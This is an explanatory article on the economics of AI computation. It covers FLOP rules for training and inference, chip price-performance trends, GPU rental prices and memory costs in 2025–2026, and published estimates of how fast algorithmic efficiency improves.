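# How better hardware and algorithms change the cost of AI, and what running many copies of a model adds

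## What determines the cost of training and running a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The cost of training and running a model depends mostly on how much arithmetic is needed and the price of each unit of arithmetic. Better chips lower the price, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Both also let the same machines run more copies of a model at once, and many copies may be able to do things that one copy can't.

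A language model processes text as *tokens*, each often a short word or part of one. Its *parameters* are the learned numbers that turn input into output, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. During *training*, a computer runs the model over trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the correct next token a little more likely. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce output. A *copy* is one running instance of the model with its own conversation or task. A thousand users can talk to a thousand copies that all use the same stored parameters.

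Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Real work never reaches the peak rate quoted by a chip's maker, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Utilisation* is the share of the peak that goes into useful work.

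### The 6ND and 2N rules

Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

These are called the "6ND" and "2N" rules, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the reasoning behind both. Nearly all of a model's computation is matrix multiplication. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter.

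Training takes three times as much computation per token as running the model, because the computer also has to work out how to change the parameters. It first runs the model forwards, at the usual 2 operations per parameter, and compares the prediction with the actual next token. Then it goes backwards through the model's layers. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives how much computation this backward pass takes. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how the error depends on those parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's input, so that it can continue to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per parameter,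 bringing the total to 6. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also puts the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward one.

Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, have many parallel blocks of parameters called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Adding experts raises the total number of parameters while the arithmetic per token stays roughly the same. The N in both rules counts only the active parameters, which are the ones a single token passes through.

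Both rules ignore some arithmetic, and the largest omission is attention over long texts. Attention is the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it, so it takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues could leave it out because they mostly worked with texts of 1,024 tokens. According to How To Scale Your Model, the ratio of attention to all other arithmetic is about the length of the text divided by eight times the model's width (the number of values representing each token inside the model). For a width of about 8,000, attention adds an eighth to the other arithmetic at 8,000 tokens and doubles the total at about 64,000. At a million tokens, standard attention would take about fifteen times as much arithmetic as everything else. The 2N estimate therefore works well for a short chat but is too low for a model working through a large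 pile of documents.

Training can also involve doing some work twice to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and How To Scale Your Model estimates that these take up 84 terabytes for one fairly ordinary configuration. Developers often keep only some of these results and recompute the rest. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise training compute from about 6 to about 8 floating-point operations per parameter per token.

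Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model writes answers and the computer adjusts the parameters to favour the good ones. A token that the model both writes and learns from takes about 2N + 6N operations. Separate models may also score the answers, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* counts their arithmetic separately. A 6ND estimate that takes D from the original body of text leaves out all the computation in this stage.

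### From arithmetic to dollars

The cost of a job is the FLOP it needs divided by the useful FLOP that a dollar buys:

Cost = FLOP needed ÷ useful FLOP per dollar

Useful FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula to convert estimates of training computation into costs.

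Under the 6ND rule, training a hypothetical model with 10^11 (a hundred billion) active parameters on 2×10^13 (twenty trillion) tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of Nvidia's widely used H100, does 1.44×10^18 useful FLOP in an hour. If the chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that is 5.76×10^17 FLOP per dollar. Training then takes 8.3 million chip-hours, or about five weeks on 10,000 chips, and costs about $21 million.

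Under the 2N rule, inference takes 2×10^11 FLOP per token, or 2×10^17 per million tokens. At the same 5.76×10^17 FLOP per dollar, a million tokens cost about $0.35.

The $21 million estimate is the right order of magnitude but not much more precise than that. The 40% is somewhat generous. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for ordinary training, though on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and they take rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The invented model would cost about $14 million to train at 35% and $1.50 an hour, and about $67 million at 15% and $3.00 an hour.

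The rental price is also a market price, so it can rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, the cost of the same training run on the same chips rose from about $14 million to about $20 million in five months. By late November 2026, the H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on a different index, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

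The cost of a job depends on both a chip's hourly price and how much work it does in that hour. For Nvidia's newer B300, EconoTimes gave a price of $10.85 an hour, while The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported $7.19 from another index. The B300 therefore costs roughly 2.4 to 3.7 times as much per hour as an H100, but it is still cheaper for any job that it speeds up by more than the price ratio.

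The $0.35 figure is less reliable than the $21 million one because it assumes the chip always has enough requests to reach 40% utilisation. Inference usually achieves lower utilisation than training, mainly because producing text one token at a time leaves the chip waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu assume only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning because it is largely inference, though their appendix gives 1 to 10%, which suggests they are unsure. At 10% utilisation, the hypothetical model costs about $1.40 per million tokens. The $0.35 is best read as a lower bound on the hardware cost, not the price a customer would pay.

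Dividing the training rule, 6ND, by the inference rule, 2N per token, gives 3D tokens, so inference has used as much arithmetic as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the invented model, that is 60 trillion tokens, which ten million people each using 20,000 tokens a day would reach in 300 days. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, likewise note that a single use of a model takes far less compute than training it, but that all the uses over its lifetime often take far more.

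Developers have a reason to prefer smaller models, because N appears in both rules and D only in the training rule. A smaller model trained on more text can match the performance of a larger one, and it costs more to train but less to run. From a published scaling law, Villalobos and Atkinson calculate that a developer could cut the arithmetic needed for inference to about a fifth this way by spending about sixteen times as much on training. This can be worthwhile for a model with millions of users, but not for one that few people will use.

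### The rest of the bill

The $21 million pays for one successful training run. Before that run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scale, produces artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases, and some runs fail. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs with total spending on computation for research and development at three companies. The final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. If the final run's share for the invented model fell in that range, all the computation behind the model would have cost roughly $90 million to $220 million.

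Those shares have wide error bars, and the OpenAI figure rests on an earlier estimate of the company's spending. They are also much lower than *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) implies, since it assumes that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run. But that paper covers the development of individual models, the newest of them from 2023, whereas a company's research budget also pays for basic research and for projects that lead nowhere. The company-wide figure seems more useful for estimating what it takes to stay in business as an AI developer.

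Research staff also account for a large part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff, including their equity, made up 29 to 49% of the total for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47 to 64%, and energy only 2 to 6%. The staff figures are rough because they rest on guesses about how much time each listed contributor spent on the project.

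Cost also depends on whether a developer rents or owns its chips. In the same study, estimates based on public rental prices were on average about twice as high as estimates that spread the purchase price over the hardware's useful life. An owner might therefore put the cost of training the invented model nearer $10 million, but would have to buy the chips first. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the final training run used up about $40 million of hardware value and energy. Either figure could be called "the cost of GPT-4", although the first is twenty times the second.

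### Fixed capability, frontier model, total spending

Claims that AI is getting cheaper and claims that it is getting more expensive are often both true because they concern different quantities. One is the cost of a *fixed capability*, which is what it costs this year to match a level of performance that an earlier model reached. Another is the cost of a *frontier model*, one of the most capable at the time. A third is *total spending*, which is what a company or the whole industry pays for all its training, experiments and inference.

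Suppose that chips and algorithms improve until anyone can match the hypothetical model for $5 million instead of $21 million. Its developer might respond by spending $60 million on a more capable successor. If the successor can do work that the old model couldn't, many more people will use it, and the developer might then spend $500 million a year on running it. Matching the old model would cost about a quarter as much as before, but the frontier model would cost almost three times as much to develop, and total spending would have risen by a much larger factor.

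Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most computation-heavy models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. This growth isn't inevitable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* points out that OpenAI has historically used about 100 times as much training computation for each full GPT generation as for the previous one, but that GPT-5 didn't follow this pattern.

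Total spending has grown even though not every release involved a record-breaking training run. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computation in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the whole industry's capital expenditure on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Adding the two figures would count some hardware twice, because the chips one company rents already appear in another company's capital expenditure.

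The evidence is less direct for fixed capabilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* expects that whatever frontier models can do will be widely available in under a year, through free models that run on a personal computer. That suggests a steep fall in the cost of *running* a given capability, but it doesn't show what the free model's developer paid to train it. Denain and Wu argue that a follower could repeat a frontier result for a fraction of the original cost, because it can skip most of the experiments. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

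## How much computation a dollar of chips buys

The usual measure of progress in chips is *price-performance*, the peak computation per second that a dollar of purchase price buys. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%) from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% in November 2026.

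The estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch added up the peak performance of all the chips that companies bought and divided it by what they paid, in 2025 dollars. This gives an average weighted by spending, so a chip that sold widely counts for more than one that was better value but sold little. The prices include the chip or module but not the server.

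Most of the growth came with one change of chip generation. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Blackwell chips accounted for about a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and almost four-fifths a year later. By then, a dollar spent on the GB300, the newest Blackwell chip in the data, bought 2.33 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100.

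Twelve quarters with only one change of chip generation are weak evidence for a steady rate. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. The average also depends on which chips companies choose or are able to buy. It fell slightly during 2023, when the H100 went from about half of all spending to 86% and displaced chips that offered more performance per dollar. In early 2025, buyers spent over $4 billion in one quarter on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules for China. It delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100.

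Google's TPU v6e, which it designed for its own data centres, delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. At least part of this gap arises because Epoch prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit, but prices Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Nvidia reported a gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026. If the GB300 earned that margin, it would cost about a quarter of its selling price to make, and at production cost it would deliver more performance per dollar than the v6e. This adjustment is crude because the margin covers everything Nvidia sells. Google does save money by training its models on its own chips, since it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin, but a customer who rents a TPU pays a margin to Google.

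In 2022, Epoch AI estimated slower growth. Across 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100) released between 2006 and 2021, price-performance grew about 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. Epoch considered a doubling time below two years implausible. The new figure is below two years, but the two studies measured different things. The older one counted each GPU model once, regardless of sales, and used 32-bit arithmetic, while AI developers have moved to shorter numbers. Its result is therefore better read as a historical trend than as a competing estimate for today's AI chips.

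### Transistors, matrix units and shorter numbers

Epoch also compares the GB300 with the P100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2016. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Nvidia's published specifications show where most of the 200-fold increase comes from.

| | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | GB300 (2025) |
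|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 15 | 80 | 208 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 19 | 990 | 2,500 |
| Peak operations × bit width, per second (quadrillions) | 0.3 | 16 | 60 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 0.7 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 250 | 700 | 1,400 |

The GB300 has about 14 times as many transistors, the switches that make up a chip's circuits. The growth comes partly from smaller transistors and partly from a larger area of silicon. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can't expose an area much larger than 860 square millimetres at once, and the H100 already takes up 814. For Blackwell, Nvidia therefore put two pieces of silicon in one package and connected them to work as one chip.

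The GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and nearly all of that gain comes from having 2.6 times as many transistors. A larger package also costs more to make, so it doesn't automatically improve price-performance. It did here because the price rose only about 1.6-fold, as Epoch's figures imply.

More transistors explain only part of the gain since 2016. At 16 bits, the GB300 is about 130 times as fast as the P100, or almost ten times as fast per transistor. Much of the gain per transistor comes from matrix units, circuits that only multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the results. A general-purpose circuit has to fetch an instruction and its inputs for each small step, which takes time and energy. A matrix unit fetches a block of numbers once and uses each number several times. Nvidia introduced these units in 2017 with the V100, which had about six times the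 P100's peak 16-bit performance but only 40% more transistors. They suit language models, whose arithmetic is nearly all of this kind. But designers could switch to matrix units only once, so later gains have to come from having more of them or running them faster.

The last factor is how many binary digits, or bits, the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. Shorter numbers also take less memory and less time to move. The H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. The GB300 also doubles its rate at 8 bits, and at 4 bits it reaches 15,000 trillion operations a second, six times its 16-bit rate.

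This makes a plain count of operations misleading. By that count, the GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 if both use 16-bit numbers, but 15 times as fast if the H100 stays at 16 bits and the GB300 uses 4. Epoch therefore multiplies a chip's peak rate by the number of bits. The H100 then scores about 16 quadrillion bit-operations a second at either 16 or 8 bits, so a manufacturer can't double a chip's score just by quoting its speed on numbers half as long. The GB300 scores 60 quadrillion at 4 bits, 3.8 times the H100's score.

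Epoch's measure overstates the improvement for a developer who needs 16-bit numbers throughout, and understates it for one who can move a model from 16 bits to 4 without making it noticeably worse. Suppose the developer of the previous section's hypothetical model, which takes 1.2×10^25 FLOP to train, uses each chip for four years at 40% utilisation. If all the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, the training run uses up about $6 million worth of H100s or $4 million worth of GB300s. The GB300s therefore save about a third, whereas Epoch's 2.33-fold improvement would imply a saving of well over half.

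Number formats can't keep getting shorter. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Rounding a model's parameters to 16 possible values introduces large errors, so Nvidia's 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each group of 16 numbers, which raises storage to about 4.5 bits per number. Chips also keep running totals in longer formats so that rounding errors don't accumulate. Going from 4 bits to 2 would leave four possible values, and going to 1 bit, the shortest possible format, would leave two. Models may start to perform poorly before formats get that short.

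Physics sets another limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3×10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. The GB300 uses about 2×10^-14 joules per bit-operation, millions of times more. The two quantities aren't strictly comparable, because one operation can erase many bits, but the gap is so wide that engineers will probably run into other obstacles first, such as moving data along wires, getting heat out of the package and making ever smaller transistors at a reasonable price.

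### Memory bandwidth and energy

A chip can only calculate with numbers that it has already read from memory. The rate at which it can read them, called *memory bandwidth*, has grown much more slowly than computing speed. From the P100 to the GB300, bandwidth rose about 11-fold while 16-bit performance rose 130-fold. Since the price rose 5.5-fold, a dollar buys only about twice as much bandwidth as it did in 2016.

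The P100 could do about 26 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, and the H100 can do about 300. A job that does fewer than 300 operations on each byte leaves some of the H100's arithmetic units idle, and generating text for a single user is well below that. Peak computation per dollar is therefore a poor guide to the cost of such jobs, and measured gains on real workloads can differ a lot from those in the specifications.

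The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has stopped widening for 16-bit arithmetic. The GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit performance and 2.4 times its bandwidth. For Rubin, the generation that followed Blackwell in 2026, Nvidia specifies a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, 2.75 times the GB300's, and 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training, 2.3 times the GB300's rate. However, faster memory has been expensive because makers of AI chips compete for a limited supply.

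Energy efficiency has also grown more slowly than raw performance. The GB300 does about 24 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the P100, an average gain of roughly 42% a year. A 2019 study by Sun and colleagues of more than 4,000 GPU models, cited by Epoch AI, found much slower growth, with operations per watt doubling every three to four years. Growth has slowed recently. Between the H100 and the GB300, 16-bit efficiency improved by only about a quarter in three years, because the GB300 gets most of its extra speed from more silicon and uses twice as much power. With 4-bit numbers and Epoch's way of counting, the improvement is about 90%.

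Electricity is a small part of what a chip costs to use. A GB300 draws 1.4 kilowatts at full power, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while renting the chip costs several dollars an hour. Energy efficiency matters more where a data centre can't get a larger power connection, because it determines how much computation the site can do.

### Why rents rose while chips improved

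SemiAnalysis reports that until late 2025, most people in the market expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived with cheaper computation. The price history published alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint fell by 44%, from about $3.05 to $1.70. By March 2026 the midpoint had risen 38%, to $2.35.

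SemiAnalysis gets these figures by surveying more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month. The survey is probably better evidence than advertised prices, because most customers negotiate longer contracts privately. SemiAnalysis also sells market research and arranges some rental deals itself, so it has a financial interest in the market.

Its explanation starts with demand. Freely available models, image and video generators and coding agents all needed more computation at about the same time, and AI developers with fresh funding competed for the same chips. New supply couldn't arrive quickly, and customers had already reserved all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026. Developers also renewed contracts on the H100s they were using, so few of those chips came back onto the market. Some customers renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

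In a shortage, the rent on a chip depends on what the next customer will pay and has little to do with what the chip cost. A better chip lowers the rent on an older one only if customers can get the better one. SemiAnalysis also points out that H100s can still offer the best value for some training jobs, while the largest models run best on the newest systems.

Rents kept rising for most of 2026, and by more for newer chips. In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from the price tracker Ornn, put the rise since January at 160% for the H200 (an H100 with more memory), 120% for the Blackwell-generation B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius,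 a company that rents out chips, raised its hourly prices on 1 October from $3.85 to $4.50 for the H100 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for the newer B300. These prices are for rentals without a long contract, so they are higher than those in the SemiAnalysis survey.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips in November. According to a summary of that article in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, one executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks. The head of another firm, Featherless AI, had just agreed contracts for two Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average. Published prices moved less, with Ornn's hourly price for the B200 falling 8.8% between 8 and 24 November before recovering slightly.

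Rents fell partly because the American government tightened its export rules in November, and Asian data centres that had planned to rent chips to Chinese companies began looking for American customers instead, according to The Business Times. In the index cited in that article, the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, which was still 58% higher than the $4.55 of a year earlier, in late 2025. A few weeks of falling rents, partly due to a change in export rules, aren't enough to tell whether the shortage is over.

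### Memory prices, margins and 2027

Memory became a large part of the cost of AI hardware in 2026. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. This memory takes roughly four times as much silicon as ordinary memory of the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply of both kinds, so when they make more for AI chips, they can make less for everything else. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts projected a further 58 to 63% rise in the second. Together, the two rises would triple the price in six months.

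Memory costs affect rents by making new servers more expensive, and they can also hold back supply. SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of components, and that some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result. Those projects would have added chips to the rental market.

Morgan Stanley put a rack of 72 next-generation Rubin chips at about $7.8 million, compared with $4 million for the equivalent GB300 rack, according to Narahari (2026) in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, a guide on the website of a company that sells access to GPUs. Memory accounts for about $2 million of the new rack and $374,000 of the old one, so it explains over 40% of the increase.

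If the estimate is right, Nvidia's specifications imply that a Rubin rack offers only about 20% more 4-bit training computation per dollar than a GB300 rack. For inference, where Nvidia quotes a higher peak, the improvement would be about 70%. These figures use one bank's estimate of the price of a whole rack, while Epoch's 49% is for chips alone. They still suggest that expensive memory could offset much of the benefit of a new generation.

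Nvidia's margin could absorb some of the increase. Suppose a chip sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make, a margin of 75%, and memory adds $3,000 to the cost. If Nvidia keeps the price the same, its margin falls to 67.5%. If it passes on only the extra cost, the price rises by 7.5%. To restore the 75% margin, it would have to charge $52,000, which is 30% more. The price therefore depends heavily on the margin Nvidia tries to keep and on whether buyers have alternatives.

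For now, Nvidia is absorbing part of the cost. It is honouring prices it had already agreed and expects its margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It plans to raise prices for its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027, and expects a margin of 72% to 73% for that year. It hasn't announced how large the increases will be or which products they will affect.

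The only figures so far come from unnamed sources. In August, Bloomberg reported that makers of servers built around Nvidia's chips had told large customers to expect price increases of more than 15% in many cases (republished in The Business Times as *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%*). The increases would apply to Blackwell and Rubin systems shipped from early 2027 and would vary with the amount of memory. Nvidia didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

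A 15% increase in server prices would by itself raise rents by less than 15%, because a provider also pays for electricity, buildings, staff and borrowing. Narahari calculates that a 17% rise in hardware prices adds 8.5 to 12% to a provider's hourly cost if hardware makes up 50 to 70% of that cost. Providers could raise rents by more than this in a shortage, but might not recover the extra cost in a surplus like November's.

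### Five months of rent against a year of chip progress

At Epoch's rate, a dollar of chips buys 1.49 times as much computation after a year. If hourly rents for the same amount of hardware rise by 38% in the meantime, a dollar of rent buys only about 8% more computation (1.49 ÷ 1.38 = 1.08). The five-month rise in H100 rents offset nearly ten months of chip progress.

This comparison assumes that the renter moves to newer chips each year. For a customer who kept renting the same H100s, a dollar bought 28% less computation in March 2026 than in October 2025. But the March rent was still 23% below the midpoint for early 2023, so a dollar bought about 30% more H100 time than it had three years before, or 9% more per year.

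Companies that already owned their H100s didn't pay more for them, and those that rented them out benefited from the increase in rental prices. Epoch puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. If the chip is always rented out, the rental income covers that price in about 21 months at $1.70 an hour, or about 15 months at $2.35, before electricity, the server and other costs. When chips are scarce, some of the gain from better and cheaper chips therefore goes to their owners rather than to renters.

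Renting a newer chip doesn't always buy more computation per dollar. At late-November rents, the B300 costs 2.4 to 3.7 times as much as the H100, but its peak performance at 16 or 8 bits is only about 2.3 to 2.5 times as high, and its memory is about 2.4 times as fast. Going by the specifications, a customer who uses those formats gets about the same computation per dollar from either chip at the lower B300 price, and over a third less from the B300 at the higher one. The B300 is better value for customers who can use its 4-bit arithmetic, or who need its larger memory and faster connections to run a model that fits poorly on H100s.

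## How better algorithms reduce the computation needed

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method matches an old result with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled. For the hypothetical model from the previous sections, this improvement would cut training computation from 1.2×10^25 FLOP to 4×10^24, and the cost from $21 million to $7 million on the same chips.

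Most estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better data, because researchers who compare finished models usually can't tell whether a newer model's improvement came from its design, its training procedure or its training data. The estimates range from less than 2x to about 60x a year, partly because they measure different things.

### Estimates from published models

One approach is to collect many published models and fit a formula that relates their performance to their size, data and release date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, on standard collections of text. Their formula starts from a scaling law in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and training tokens D grow:

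Loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more useful by a fixed percentage every year, so a newer model performs like a larger, older model trained on more text. Since training takes about 6ND operations, the yearly gains in N and D multiply to give the gain in computation. In the best-fitting version, the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3). It therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year, which later work usually rounds to 3.

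Extended over 2014 to 2023, this rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, while the computation developers used grew about a million-fold. No comparison between models in the dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. The formula also treats all developers as equally efficient at any one date, although their efficiency differs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

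*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and allows efficiency to differ between developers. Progress shared by the whole field cut the computation needed for a given score by 7.5x between the first and last periods studied, or roughly 3.5x a year. The differences between developers were larger, at up to 61x. Even among the major developers' own models, after adjusting for developer and date, those at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, so an average rate of progress describes any one model poorly.

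Single tests like MMLU-Pro only work for a few years before most new models score close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training computation:

Capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

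Here k measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

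This figure depends heavily on k. In the formula, a lower k means that computation explains less of the progress and algorithms explain more. The Llama 2 models give about 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20x. Each family has only four models, and statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1x and 50x.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing AI capability falls. Scher wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI. For each of several levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any model before them. The median decline across levels is 16x a year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels with better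 data is about 60x a year.

The individual lines fall by 2x to 30,000x a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the computation or less, and algorithms obviously didn't improve that much in a week. Scher found that leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama model still gives a median of 16x and a weighted average of 44x, so outliers don't fully explain the fast rates. Scher's overall estimate was 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in an appendix to their 2025 paper, got a median of about 10x and a range of 2x to 400x, and considered it unreliable.

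In image recognition too, the measured rate of progress depends on the accuracy level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the computation needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while for 88% accuracy it halved every 0.7 months.

The 3x, 6x and 16–60x figures can all be roughly right because they measure different things. The 3x figure covers only *pretraining*, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and stops in 2023. The 6x figure is based on benchmarks, so it also includes some gains from later training stages, but it leaves out models that learned from a larger model's output. Scher's 16–60x figures include those models. They also use reasoning models' scores at the highest effort setting, where the models write out long chains of thought before answering, but don't count the extra inference. Some of the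 computation apparently saved in training is therefore needed when the model is used. Developers may also train newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make both benchmark-based figures too high.

Agreement between estimates doesn't always make them more reliable, either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools training estimates with one derived from inference prices because the two rates are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such figures are similar by coincidence, and that the inference gains come mostly from small models that learn from large ones.

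### Testing one innovation at a time

Experiments can show which innovations produced the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reversed one improvement at a time in a small modern language model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this an *ablation*. The improvements included methods for encoding each token's position in the text, keeping the model's internal values in a stable range, and adjusting its parameters during training.

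Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than 1.5x. A few came close to 2x, and the schedules for changing the size of training steps made almost no difference. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older type of model, predicts a 21.7x improvement, but using all the changes together gave only 7.9x. Presumably several of the innovations fix the same problems, so a developer who already uses one gains less from the next.

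Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts designs (2x), better data (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.6x). The total was still under 100x, compared with the 22,000x implied by the 2024 regression. They suspected that some innovations save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones, and tested this with the two biggest changes of the period.

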